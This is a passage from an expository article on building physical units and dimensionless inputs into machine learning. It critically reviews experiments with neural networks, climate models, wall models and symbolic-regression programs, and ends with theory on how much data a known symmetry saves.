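A ratio becomes infinite when its denominator is zero. In the part of their paper about searching for formulas, Villar and colleagues therefore never divided by the dot product of two vectors, which is zero whenever the vectors are perpendicular. Even without exact zeros, dimensionless numbers can differ enormously in size, which makes deep networks harder to train. *S-Frame Discrepancy Correction Models for Data-Informed Reynolds Stress Closure* (2020) gets around this by replacing an input *a* with

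$$\frac{a}{|a| + |b|},$$

where *b* is another quantity with the same units. The result keeps the sign of *a*, always lies between −1 and 1, and stays finite if only *b* is zero. The disadvantage is that large ratios become hard to tell apart. If *a* is 1,000 times *b*, the result is 0.9990, and if it is 10,000 times *b*, the result is 0.9999.

There is usually more than one way to restore the output's units. For the spring, *mgL* also has units of energy. Since it equals $kL^2$ times *mg*/(*kL*), switching to it only changes the function the model has to learn, from $x^2/2$ to $x/2$. A straight line is easier to learn, so *mgL* looks like the better choice for this problem. But a model that multiplies by *mgL* could only predict zero energy for a spring bouncing on a space station, where *g* is effectively zero. Villar and colleagues suggest training a model for each possible scale and combining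 their predictions.

We also have to decide how to measure errors during training. If we measure them in joules, large, stiff springs count for much more than small ones. If we divide by $kL^2$ first, a given relative error counts about equally for both. The model is units-equivariant either way, but the choice may affect which examples it predicts accurately.

The choice of base units matters too. In the vegetation model, Villar and colleagues keep litres separate from metres, so the 16 parameters have four base units (litres, grams, days and metres) and give 12 dimensionless numbers. Converting litres to cubic metres would leave three base units and therefore 13 dimensionless numbers. The extra one could be water depth divided by plot width, which has no effect in this model.

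### A double pendulum and desert plants

Villar and colleagues first tried the recipe on a simulated double pendulum, in which one weight hangs by a spring from a pivot and a second weight hangs by another spring from the first. The task was to predict the motion over 60 time steps from the starting positions and momenta. They compared two networks that each learned a formula for the total energy and used the laws of mechanics to calculate the motion from it. One network had ordinary inputs and the other had dimensionless ones. Both had 32 inputs and the same number of adjustable weights, so the dimensionless network did not benefit from being smaller. The ordinary network was a strong baseline because it already had rotational symmetry built in and was the best available method for this problem.

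The 30,000 training examples had masses, stiffnesses, spring lengths and gravity between 1 and 2. The table gives the average relative error on three sets of 500 test examples, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Test examples | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | .0055 ± .0030 | .0061 ± .0024 |
| Everything with kilograms in its units multiplied by a factor between 3 and 7 | .3669 ± .0050 | .0089 ± .0034 |
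| Masses, stiffnesses and spring lengths between 1 and 5 | .1885 ± .0031 | .0435 ± .0047 |

On examples like the training data, the ordinary network did slightly better, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. With this much data, dimensionless inputs evidently gave no advantage within the training range.

The 41-fold difference in the second row follows by construction and mostly reflects how badly the ordinary network extrapolates. If we multiply all the masses, stiffnesses and momenta by 5, the weights follow the same paths as before, and the numbers are the same as if we had made the unit of mass one fifth as large. None of the dimensionless inputs change, so the dimensionless network's error should have stayed at .0061. It rose to .0089 only because the error measure adds squared positions to squared momenta, which have different units.

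The third row is a better test, because the dimensionless network also had to extrapolate. The ratio of the two masses ranged from 1/2 to 2 in training and from 1/5 to 5 in this test. For each weight and its spring, *mg*/(*kL*) ranged from 0.25 to 4 in training and from 0.04 to 10 in this test. The dimensionless network's error rose sevenfold, compared with 34-fold for the ordinary network. Some of these test pendulums are still rescaled versions of training pendulums, so part of the advantage is again automatic.

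The vegetation test involved no extrapolation. In dry regions, plants often grow in bands, and a standard model describes this with three equations, for surface water, soil water and plant density. Villar and colleagues simulated a plot 200 metres square for 200 days, drawing the physical parameters from between half and one and a half times their usual values. They then fitted linear regressions to predict the final average plant density. The ordinary regression had 33 inputs (the 16 parameters, their reciprocals and a constant), and the dimensionless regression had 25 (the 12 dimensionless numbers, their reciprocals and a constant).

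With 1,000 training runs and 100 test runs, the mean squared error was 26.3 for the ordinary regression and 12.6 for the dimensionless one. The typical error in plant density therefore fell from about 5.1 to 3.5 grams per square metre. The test setup did not guarantee this gain, because the training and test parameters came from the same ranges.

It is less clear that the units caused the gain. Four of the 16 parameters, including the size of the plot, never varied, so the ordinary regression effectively had 25 inputs rather than 33. The ordinary regression was also at a disadvantage because a linear regression can't multiply its inputs together. Most of the dimensionless numbers are products of several parameters, so the dimensionless regression received useful products as inputs. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary regression products too, without requiring their units to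 cancel. The researchers also left out the runs in which all the plants died, a significant share of the total, so neither regression had to predict whether the plants would survive.

### Robot cars that share their data

Differently sized machines could pool their data if dimensionless inputs let a model apply what it has learned from one size of machine to another. Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023), in *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, tested this on three small robot cars. The model had to predict a car's forward position, sideways position and heading after it braked to a stop with its front wheels turned. They used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the speed is above 3 metres per second.

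They began with a simple simulation in which the result depends only on the initial speed *v*, the deceleration *a*, the steering angle $\delta$ and the distance *l* between the axles. The Pi theorem reduces these four inputs to two, $al/v^2$ and $\delta$, and the model predicts positions as multiples of *l*. They then repeated the comparison with 540 real braking runs for each car, on three surfaces, using cameras to record where it stopped. For the real cars they added friction, gravity and the loads on the front and rear wheels, which made eight ordinary inputs or five dimensionless ones. The table shows how many times smaller the average error was with dimensionless inputs:

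| Training data | Simulation | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| The same car | 1.93 | 1.11 |
| One of the other cars | 11.76 | 1.05 |
| All three cars | 4.80 | 1.11 |

The twelvefold gain in the simulation is largely automatic. If all the training data come from one car, *l* never changes, and an ordinary model can't learn how length affects the result. The dimensionless model doesn't have to learn this separately, because doubling *l* has the same effect on $al/v^2$ as doubling the deceleration *a*.

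On the real cars, most of the gain disappeared. The two models had similar learning curves, so dimensionless inputs didn't noticeably reduce the amount of data needed. When the researchers trained on one car and tested on another, dimensionless inputs raised the average error in forward position from 30 to 38 centimetres, although they lowered the error in heading from 0.20 to 0.15 radians. When the researchers trained and tested on the same car, the error in heading rose from 0.048 to 0.060 radians.

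Therrien and colleagues blame measurement noise, the complicated grip between tyre and ground, and an incomplete list of inputs, which leaves out suspension stiffness, for example. Omitting an input is the same kind of failure as leaving Planck's constant out of the black-body calculation, but it is harder to notice here because the predictions are only somewhat worse. If a missing property with units affects where the car stops, the model's rule for scaling from one car to another is wrong.

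Two other changes improved predictions for the real cars more than dimensionless inputs did. The first was training on all three cars instead of one, which cut the ordinary model's error in forward position from 12.3 to 5.4 centimetres. Switching to dimensionless inputs then reduced it only to 5.1. The second was adding two dimensionless numbers that compare the available grip with the forces the manoeuvre requires. With data from all three cars, this raised the average gain from 1.11 to 1.28. Choosing those two numbers required knowledge of how tyres lose grip, because units alone don't identify them as useful.

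The study also compared dimensionless inputs with ordinary rescaling. In the simulation, dividing each column by its largest value had almost no effect, while dimensionless inputs helped a lot. Rescaling could hardly have made a difference here, because a decision tree only compares each value with a threshold, and multiplying a whole column by a constant just moves the threshold. Rescaling often helps when training a neural network, so we can infer little about networks from this comparison.

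The same idea applies to controllers. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, trained controllers in simulation to handle a pendulum and to balance a pole on a moving cart. For the cart, their method divides its position by the pole's length *L* and multiplies the controller's dimensionless output by the pole's weight, *Mg*, to get the force to apply. They report that controllers trained on a single system still worked well after its physical properties changed. As with the ideal springs in the first section, we can choose units in which *L*, *M* and *g* all equal 1, so changing them doesn't give the controller a new problem. But the controller has to receive their true values, and the match is exact only if other quantities with units, such as the cart's mass or the time between decisions, also change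 in proportion.

### Friction on a wing

Simulating the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface would take far too much computing time, so engineers use a *wall model*, which estimates the friction on the surface from the flow a short distance away. The standard one, the equilibrium model, is based on the logarithmic law from the previous section. It is less reliable where the pressure changes quickly along the surface or where the flow is about to separate from it.

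Ling, Hayat and colleagues (2025), in *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I*, trained a neural network to replace it. They started from six quantities: the air's density and viscosity, its speeds $u_1$ and $u_2$ at two heights above the surface, the lower of those heights $n_1$, and a velocity $u_p$ that represents the change in pressure along the surface. An automatic search for the most informative combinations reduced these to three dimensionless inputs,

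$$\frac{u_1 n_1}{\nu}, \qquad \frac{u_2 n_1}{\nu}, \qquad \frac{u_p n_1}{\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity divided by the density. All three have the form of a Reynolds number. The network's output has the same form, with the friction velocity $u_\tau$ from the logarithmic law in place of $u_1$.

The pressure input is a good example of how to handle signs. Pressure can rise or fall along the surface, and the difference matters a great deal, because rising pressure can make the flow separate. Let *P* be the change in pressure per metre divided by the density. Then $\nu P$ has the units of a velocity cubed, and for a stationary surface Ling and colleagues define

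$$u_p = \operatorname{sign}(P)\, |\nu P|^{1/3}.$$

This gives a positive velocity when the pressure rises, a negative one when it falls, and zero when it is constant. The network never has to divide by it.

The researchers trained the network on about a million data points from 67 fairly simple flows, including flows in channels, over a smooth bump and under changing pressure. They evaluated it on 140 flows, including those 67. It beat the equilibrium model in 90% of the tests, and its error was below 20% in 98% of the flows. The equilibrium model was slightly better for channels, pipes and artificial data generated from the logarithmic law, the cases it was designed for.

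These are good results, but they don't show that dimensionless inputs are better than ordinary ones. The equilibrium model also uses dimensionless numbers, so both models are independent of units, and the network's advantage must come from its extra inputs and its varied training data. To measure the effect of dimensionless inputs, the researchers would have needed to train a similar network on the six original quantities, which they didn't do.

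The study shows some limits of dimensionless inputs. Only one of the training flows, the smooth bump, had a curved wall. When the researchers retrained the network without it, its accuracy fell on all but two of the flows with curved walls. Dimensionless inputs let the network apply what it learned from one flow to a similar flow of a different size or speed, but they can't replace data on a different kind of flow. Errors elsewhere in a simulation can also outweigh any improvement. In a full simulation of air passing over a three-dimensional bump, using a common approximation for the smallest eddies, the network predicted no separation at all and the equilibrium model predicted far too little. Both did poorly because the approximation gave them the wrong speeds as inputs.

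*Role of physics in physics-informed machine learning* deals with a simpler problem, very slow flow past solid ellipsoids. After dimensional analysis of the data, both deep networks and sparse regression (which looks for a formula with few terms) recovered Stokes's law for a sphere and produced a new formula for an ellipsoid at an angle to the flow. Recovering Stokes's law is fairly easy, since units already give the formula up to a constant if we know that density has no effect. The tilted ellipsoid is harder because its proportions and angle have no units, so the model has to learn their effect from data. The study concludes that methods for discovering equations need other physical symmetries as well.

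### Predicting a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to contain individual storms, so they need some way to estimate how storms heat and moisten each cell. Neural networks can learn this from detailed simulations, but they often fail when the climate is warmer than in their training data. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, tried to fix this by changing the inputs to quantities whose distributions stay nearly the same as the climate warms. They made three replacements:

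- *Relative humidity* replaces specific humidity. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air, and relative humidity compares it with the most that the air can hold at its temperature.
- The buoyancy of a rising plume of air replaces temperature.
- The flow of heat carried by evaporating water is divided by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

They trained networks on simulated planets with surface temperatures 4 °C below a reference climate. Some of these planets were covered entirely by ocean, and others had continents like Earth's. The table shows the mean squared errors:

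| Trained on | Tested on | Original inputs | Transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Same climate | 172 | 169 |
| Cold ocean planet | Ocean planet 8 °C warmer | 2,167 | 422 |
| Cold ocean planet | Cold planet with continents | 1,098 | 297 |
| Cold planet with continents | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 |

As with the double pendulum, the new inputs made little difference within the training climate and a large difference outside it. The error of 422 in the warm climate is not far above the 362 of a network trained there on the original inputs. A linear regression on the original inputs had an error of 759 in the warm climate, much lower than that of the corresponding network, although the regression was less accurate in the cold climate. So the network's extra flexibility made its predictions worse when it had to extrapolate.

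This improvement had little to do with units. Specific humidity is a mass divided by a mass, so it is already dimensionless, and dimensional analysis gives no reason to replace it with relative humidity. Yet this replacement alone cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten. It works because warm air can hold more water vapour, roughly 7% more for each degree, so specific humidity in a warm climate often exceeds any value in the training data, while relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 100%. The method also replaces temperature with buoyancy, which still has units of metres per second squared. Beucler and colleagues distinguish their method from making inputs dimensionless.

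Independence of units is exact, but this kind of invariance is only approximate and may fail. In the last row of the table, where a network was trained on the planet with continents and tested on the ocean planet, the transformed inputs increased the error by about a quarter. One of the replacements is known to work less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same rule as over the sea. Adding two standard techniques against overfitting brought the error with transformed inputs down to 229, slightly below the 247 with the original ones. All these errors come from comparing the networks' outputs with stored simulations, an easier test than running a network inside a climate model, where its mistakes can build up.

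Beucler and colleagues also tested whether the transformed inputs still help when the training data include both the cold and the warm climate. They trained networks on increasing amounts of mixed data, and the transformed inputs gave the smaller error in about 95% of the comparisons. The advantage was clearest when there was plenty of data, although built-in knowledge might be expected to matter most when data are scarce.

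## What do units add to a search for formulas?

A trained network can predict well, but its thousands of weights don't show what law it has learned. *Symbolic regression* searches for an explicit formula instead. A program receives a table of measurements and tries combinations of variables, constants and operations, such as addition and cosines, until one fits. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) gives Johannes Kepler's work on Mars as an early example done by hand. After four years and about 40 failed attempts, he found that the planet's orbit is an ellipse.

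A correct formula also extrapolates better than a neural network. In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) fitted both to points from a damped oscillation. Both matched the points, but only the formula stayed close to the true curve outside their range.

A search for formulas has too many candidates to check them all. With *s* symbols, there are $s^n$ strings of length *n*. For 15 symbols and a length of 35, that is about 1.5 × 10⁴¹ strings, and checking them at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁴ years. Many of these strings are meaningless or duplicates, but far too many remain. Error on the data is also an unreliable guide to the right formula, because a formula can fit better while its form gets further from the correct one. For example, a long polynomial can match a cosine almost perfectly over a limited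 range. Units let a program reject formulas regardless of how well they fit.

### Counting terms for a pendulum on a spring

Villar and colleagues counted how many candidate terms units rule out in a simple case, a single weight swinging on a spring. The task was to find the formula for its total energy *E* from its mass *m*, position **q** and momentum **p**, the spring's stiffness *k* and natural length *L*, and gravity **g**. They listed possible terms, each a product of powers of these quantities and their dot products, and fitted a weighted sum of them. With exponents between −2 and 2, and some restrictions on the dot products, there were 187,500 terms. Only 286 of them were dimensionless, about one in 656.

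The correct formula needs just five of the 286. If *p* and *q* are the lengths of the two vectors, it is

$$\frac{E}{kL^2} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p^2}{mkL^2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q^2}{L^2} - \frac{q}{L} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{kL^2}.$$

Ordinary least squares found these weights from 8,192 examples. A method called LASSO, which favours sums with few terms, found them from only 128. When the researchers added 500 randomly chosen terms that did have units, both methods got the weights wrong, and the squared error on new examples was about ten times as large.

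This result doesn't quite show that units were what mattered, because the experiment didn't test whether adding 500 irrelevant dimensionless terms would have done as much harm. It is also odd that least squares failed, since 8,192 noise-free examples should in principle be enough to determine 786 weights. Terms of very different sizes may have caused numerical problems. The full list of 187,500 terms was too long to test at all, which is perhaps the best argument for using units here.

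### Simplify, forbid or penalise

Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, uses units to simplify the problem before it searches. One of its test cases is Newton's law of gravitation written in coordinates:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2}.$$

Here $\Delta x = x_2 - x_1$ is the difference between the two bodies' *x* coordinates, and likewise for *y* and *z*. The nine inputs (*G*, two masses and six coordinates) have three independent dimensions, so the program replaces them with six dimensionless numbers, $m_2/m_1$ and five ratios of lengths. It then fits a neural network to the data and uses the network's estimates of the force at unmeasured points to test for further simplifications. It finds that the *y* and *z* coordinates matter only through their differences, which removes two more inputs, and that the mass ratio is a separate factor. It then uses polynomial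 fits to find the remaining parts of the formula. *FIND* (Xiao, Cheng and Suo, 2025) also starts from units. Its program considers only products of powers with suitable units and fits a polynomial to them, refining the exponents in steps that shrink from 1 to 0.1.

Tenachi and colleagues object that making the variables dimensionless before the search discards useful restrictions. A program may then try $m_2/m_1 - x_2/x_1$, whereas in the original variables it could never subtract a length from a mass. This is a good point about searching, but units don't rule that expression out, because multiplying it by $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$ gives the difference of two forces, which is dimensionally consistent. The two approaches allow the same functions but differ in which ones can be written briefly, and this matters because most programs favour short formulas.

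PhySO, a program by Tenachi and colleagues, keeps the original variables and rules out symbols with inconsistent units as it builds each formula. It writes each operation before its operands, so $v_0 + x/t$ becomes the string $+\;v_0\;/\;x\;t$. To choose each symbol, a neural network assigns a probability to every option, and the program sets the probability of any symbol with the wrong units to zero, then draws one of the rest at random.

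Suppose we want a formula for a velocity, with at most five symbols, from the operations +, / and cos and the variables $v_0$ (a velocity), *x* (a length) and *t* (a time):

| Place to fill | Units required | Symbols allowed | Symbol drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole formula | velocity | +, /, $v_0$ | + |
| First term of the sum | velocity | +, /, $v_0$ | $v_0$ |
| Second term of the sum | velocity | +, /, $v_0$ | / |
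| Numerator | not yet fixed | $v_0$, *x*, *t* | *x* |
| Denominator | time | *t* | *t* |

A cosine can't fill any of the first three places because it has no units. The numerator could have any units at first, since the denominator might compensate, but the length limit leaves room for only one variable. If the program had drawn *t* for the numerator, the denominator would have needed units of time squared divided by length. No variable has those units, so the program would have had to discard the whole formula.

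Tenachi and colleagues count 268 possible expressions in this example, of which only 6 have the right units. Counting redundant forms such as $v_0/(t/t)$ gives larger numbers but a similar proportion. Dead ends are still common. A shorter paper, *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023), reports that the program discards about 90% of its expressions early in training. Tenachi and colleagues therefore also give the network the required units as an input, so that it can learn to avoid dead ends. After each batch of 10,000 expressions, the program fits any free constants to the data and adjusts the network to make formulas like the best 5% more likely.

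A gentler option is to penalize formulas with inconsistent units. PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. If the user supplies units, it can add a penalty to the error of any formula that violates them. A penalized formula may stay in the population long enough to be changed into a consistent one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, apply their penalty only to formulas that already fit fairly well, because they think strict rules early on can make a search discard promising forms.

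### PhySO's results

Udrescu and Tegmark also created what became the standard test, a set of 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from other textbooks. AI Feynman found all 100 of the Feynman equations and 90% of the harder ones, while Eureqa, the best earlier program, found 71 of the Feynman equations and 15% of the harder ones. These gains came from combining units with several other simplifications.

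Tenachi and colleagues ran PhySO on 116 of the equations, with up to a million candidate formulas for each. The table shows how often three programs recovered the exact equation. The noise-free figures for the other two programs come from *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (Bruneton, 2025), which collected them from earlier papers.

| Program | Uses units | No noise | 10% noise |
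|---|---|---|---|
| PhySO | yes | 58.5% | over 53% |
| AI Feynman 2.0 | yes | about 53% | 0.7% |
| uDSR | no | about 70% | 10.7% |

PhySO's rate also stayed roughly level at 0.1% and 1% noise, while the rates of many strong competitors nearly halved at 0.1%. AI Feynman 2.0 also uses units, but it did worst of the three with 10% noise. Its search for simplifications is very sensitive to noise, and uDSR uses similar techniques. PhySO doesn't use them, which may explain its resistance to noise as much as units do.

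DSR is the closest comparison without units. It trains a network much as PhySO does, and it recovered about 42% of the equations from data without noise. Tenachi and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference between the two to units. But they wrote PhySO from scratch, with different settings, and it could try twice as many formulas as DSR. DSR's score also includes a few problems from another benchmark. Tenachi and colleagues argue that none of this matters much, because PhySO usually finds the answer early or not at all. That is plausible, but how much units help remains uncertain.

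They isolated units better in a smaller test, where they switched off parts of PhySO on six formulas from physics and astronomy:

| | Network doesn't receive units | Network receives units |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent symbols allowed | 37% | 47% |
| Inconsistent symbols forbidden | 63% | 100% |

A search that chose symbols at random but forbade inconsistent ones also recovered 37%, so the unit rules alone did about as well as the trained network alone. These effects are large, but the test covered only six formulas, with five noise-free runs of each, and the program received the correct units for every unknown constant. But for one formula, which describes the density of dark matter around a galaxy, forbidding inconsistent symbols without giving the network the units reduced recovery from 100% to 40%. That formula was easy to find without the restrictions, which slowed the search.

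### One program with and without units

Bruneton ran a larger controlled comparison on 117 of the benchmark's equations. His program, QDSR, evolves formulas as PySR does, but sorts them by features such as length and number of constants and keeps the best formula of each type. This stops the population from converging on one mediocre solution. When units are switched on, the program can exchange parts of two formulas only if the parts have the same dimension.

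| Version of QDSR | Exact recovery |
|---|---|
| Without units | 74.2% |
| With units | 85.1% |
| With units and extra variables | 91.6% |

Units eliminated about two fifths of the failures. They helped most with formulas containing distances. The program always found $\sqrt{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2}$ with units and never without them. But even without units, it did better than PhySO with them and better than Bruneton's own runs of PySR, which recovered 65.8%. On this benchmark, the search method seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses units.

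The extra variables in the last row are dimensionless ratios and sums of squared differences between variables with the same units. For Newton's law in coordinates, Bruneton adds 50 of them to the original nine. One of them is the squared distance between the two bodies, so the law becomes $Gm_1m_2$ divided by that variable. Recovery was zero without the extra variables, with or without units, and 100% with them. Units determine which variables can be combined in this way, but the idea of using sums of squared differences comes from geometry, and it suits a benchmark with many distances.

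Units alone determine 26 of the 117 equations (22%) up to a constant. These equations are simple products of powers, and both PySR and QDSR without units found all of them, so the gain of 11 points came from harder equations.

### Language models that propose formulas

Language models are trained on many formulas, so they can suggest likely ones from a description of the problem. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) combines a language model with PySR, which does the searching. The language model proposes starting formulas with consistent units, suggests useful transformations of the variables, and infers missing units from the description. The system recovered 95% of the 100 Feynman equations, slightly above QDSR's rate on a somewhat larger set.

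We can't tell how much the units contributed to InsightSR's success, because the researchers didn't run it without them. InsightSR is sensitive to noise. Its formulas were accurate to within 10% at every test point for 97% of the equations without noise, 79% at a noise level of 0.001, and 37% at 0.05.

In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested what units add. They trained a small language model on 160,000 artificial equations to produce formulas directly from data. They made the equations by generating random formulas and randomly assigning physical quantities to the variables until the units balanced. Training with the variables' names and units raised accuracy from 42.97% to 43.75%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 256 equations, which would make the difference two equations. The average numerical fit got slightly worse.

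The gain may have been tiny partly because the physical quantities were assigned at random, so knowledge of real physics couldn't help the model. The units were still valid information about each formula, but the model made little use of them. A later stage of training gave no reward to any formula with inconsistent units. Accuracy rose to 46.48%, but that stage also introduced rewards for correct structure and good fit, so we can't tell how much the unit check contributed.

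With repeated refinement, SymbolicLM reached 55.1% on the artificial equations, compared with 50.6% for PySR and 33.6% for GPT-5.5. On 119 Feynman equations, it beat PySR by one equation. The GPT-5.5 result probably understates what current models can do, because the paper's prompt required one final formula from 200 data points. A model that can write and run programs could use PySR.

The older unit-based programs are not obsolete. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses PhySO as a comparison and describes it as state of the art. The best evidence that units help still comes from tests of PhySO and QDSR, which build the rules for units into the search itself. For language models, there is little evidence either way so far.

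### Unknown constants and rules of thumb

PhySO requires the units of every constant that may appear in the formula, but someone looking for a new law often doesn't know which constants it contains. Tenachi and colleagues suggest supplying one adjustable constant for each variable, with the same units as that variable. In a test on the terminal speed of a falling object, the program combined a constant with units of velocity and one with units of area to make the acceleration the formula needed. In other tests it recovered the gravitational constant and the gas constant, along with their units. The extra constants enlarge the search, and Tenachi and colleagues acknowledge that such problems are typically harder.

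By default, PySR lets a constant take whatever units balance the formula, which is convenient but greatly weakens the unit check. As with the falling objects in the first section, a formula such as $x = 4.91\,t^2$ passes because the coefficient can make up for any mismatch in units. The check still rejects $\cos t$ but accepts $\cos(2.1\,t)$, so a formula often needs an extra constant to pass, which makes it longer.

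Many useful empirical formulas look dimensionally inconsistent as written. The standard North American wind-chill formula contains the wind speed in kilometres per hour raised to the power 0.16, multiplied by a number and added to a temperature. A program that allows only dimensionless constants would reject this formula, however well it predicted how cold people feel. QDSR couldn't build the wind-speed term, because apart from square roots it raises quantities with units only to whole-number powers. Dividing the wind speed by 1 kilometre per hour first gets around this, but then the units no longer restrict how wind speed enters the formula.

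In other cases there may be no exact law to find. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* considers a hospital monitor that records a patient's blood pressure *B*, lung volume *V*, pulse *P* and body weight *W* (measured as a mass). The combination $BV^{1/3}/(P^2W)$ is dimensionless, but nothing guarantees it is constant or even useful, so one has to test it statistically on the data.

### Answers that are already in textbooks

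The Feynman benchmark makes the search easier than it would be in research. Every problem comes with a complete list of variables, and the benchmark treats constants of nature such as *G* and Planck's constant as ordinary inputs that vary from example to example. In the black-body problem, the hard part was discovering that Planck's constant belonged on the list. Bruneton also notes complaints that the benchmark contains overly simple and redundant equations and unrealistic ranges of values.

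A further problem with testing language models is that their training data probably includes the answers. A newer benchmark, LLM-SRBench, is meant to prevent recall by rearranging known equations. For example, one Feynman equation gives the electric field of a pair of opposite charges, and the rearranged version gives the strength of the pair in terms of the field. InsightSR solved 80% of these problems, while the best earlier system it was compared with solved 50%. But a model that has memorized the original equation can derive the new one with a line of algebra, so some of these solutions could still depend on recall.

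A search on real measurements can also end with a formula other than the accepted one. Tenachi and colleagues gave PhySO data on exploding stars, which astronomers use to work out how fast the universe has expanded at different times. PhySO found the standard formula during its search, then found others that were simpler and fitted better. The researchers don't take this as evidence against the standard theory, because the data were noisy, came mostly from nearby stars and left out other observations that support it. Units couldn't help to choose between the formulas because the only input was a dimensionless measure of how much the universe has expanded since the light left the star. Any function of that input, multiplied by a constant with the right units, would have passed the unit check.

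## How much data does a known symmetry save in theory?

In experiments, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from units. In theory, we can compare two learners that differ only in whether they respect a symmetry. Precise results exist for rotations, reflections and reorderings. The standard proofs don't cover changes of units, but the main reason to expect a saving in data still applies.

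### Why more inputs need more data

Suppose we measure an unknown function on an evenly spaced grid and predict its value elsewhere from the nearest measurement. Halving the spacing takes twice as many points with one input and 2⁶ = 64 times as many with six. If we know only that the function has a limited slope, the error is proportional to the spacing, so halving the error with six inputs also takes 64 times as much data. Statisticians call this rapid growth in data as inputs are added the *curse of dimensionality*.

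Smoothness helps. If the function has *s* well-behaved derivatives, we can fit a small polynomial in each neighbourhood of width *h*, with an error of about $h^s$. But the measurements are also noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$. If there are *n* of them spread over *d* dimensions, each neighbourhood contains about $nh^d$, and averaging leaves a squared error of about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. The total squared error is therefore roughly

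$$h^{2s} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n h^d}.$$

Wide neighbourhoods blur the function and narrow ones leave too much noise. The best width makes the two terms about equal, which gives

$$\text{squared error} \approx \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

The exponent is close to 1 for a very smooth function of a few variables. As *d* grows, the exponent approaches 0, and extra data then reduce the error very slowly.

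### Fewer dimensions or more examples

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out how a symmetry changes this formula. They studied *kernel ridge regression*, which compares a new input with every training example, adds up the weighted similarities, and penalises rough functions. To build in a symmetry, they used a measure of similarity that depends only on which orbits the two inputs are on. They proved that the expected squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, scales as

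$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, \mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here *M* is the space of possible inputs and *G* is the symmetry group. *M*/*G* is the space we get by shrinking each orbit to a single point, vol(*M*/*G*) is its volume, and *d* is its dimension.

A finite group doesn't change the dimension, but it divides the volume by the number of transformations it contains, which has the same effect as multiplying *n* by that number. For example, if the answer doesn't depend on the order of ten objects, the effect is the same as having 10!, or about 3.6 million, times as many training examples. A continuous group lowers the dimension. A cloud of *m* points in space has 3*m* coordinates, but if we can rotate and shift the cloud without changing the answer, *d* falls to 3*m* − 6.

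Suppose that *s* = 4 and that a symmetry reduces *d* from 6 to 3. The exponent rises from 4/7 to 8/11. Ignoring constants, we can calculate how much more data it takes to cut the squared error by a factor of 100:

$$100^{7/4} \approx 3{,}160 \quad (d=6), \qquad\qquad 100^{11/8} \approx 560 \quad (d=3).$$

The advantage of having fewer dimensions grows with the accuracy required. Cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 takes 10 million times as much data in six dimensions and about 316,000 times as much in three. A finite group would make every example more useful, but cutting the error by a factor of 100 in six dimensions would still take about 3,160 times as much data.

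The saving also depends heavily on smoothness. With *s* = 20, a hundredfold improvement takes about 200 times the data in six dimensions and 140 times in three. Many physical laws are very smooth over the range we measure, so the saving may be modest for them.

The proof works by counting waves. Any smooth function on *M* is a sum of waves with finer and finer patterns, and the learner has to estimate the size of each one. On a circle, the waves are sines and cosines, and a left–right reflection leaves about half of them unchanged. On a sphere, if the function must stay the same under every rotation about a fixed axis, only 11 of the 121 independent waves up to the tenth level of detail remain, and only 101 of the 10,201 up to the hundredth. A finite group therefore removes a roughly constant fraction of the fine waves, while the fraction removed by a continuous group grows as the waves get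 finer.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method, even one that uses the symmetry, can beat this rate for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Estimating Probability Divergences under Invariances* (2023) finds the same two kinds of saving for estimating from samples how much two probability distributions differ.

### Large groups need large datasets

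The full gain from a finite symmetry group appears only when there is enough data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), Bietti, Venturi and Bruna showed this for functions on a sphere that stay the same when we reorder the coordinates. With *n* training examples, the effective number of examples is always at least *n*, and it approaches *n* times the size of the group as *n* grows.

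Five coordinates can be ordered in 120 ways. But a learner with little data can estimate only the simplest patterns, and the symmetry rules out a smaller share of those. For example, there are five independent linear functions of five coordinates, and only one, the sum, stays the same when the coordinates are reordered. At that stage the saving is closer to a factor of 5 than 120. The larger factor applies to fine patterns, which take a lot of data to estimate.

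A finite group also does not remove the curse of dimensionality. For functions with a limited slope on a ten-dimensional sphere, the squared error falls as $n^{-1/6}$ with or without the symmetry, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Bietti and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this exponent under their assumptions.

### Averaging a finished predictor

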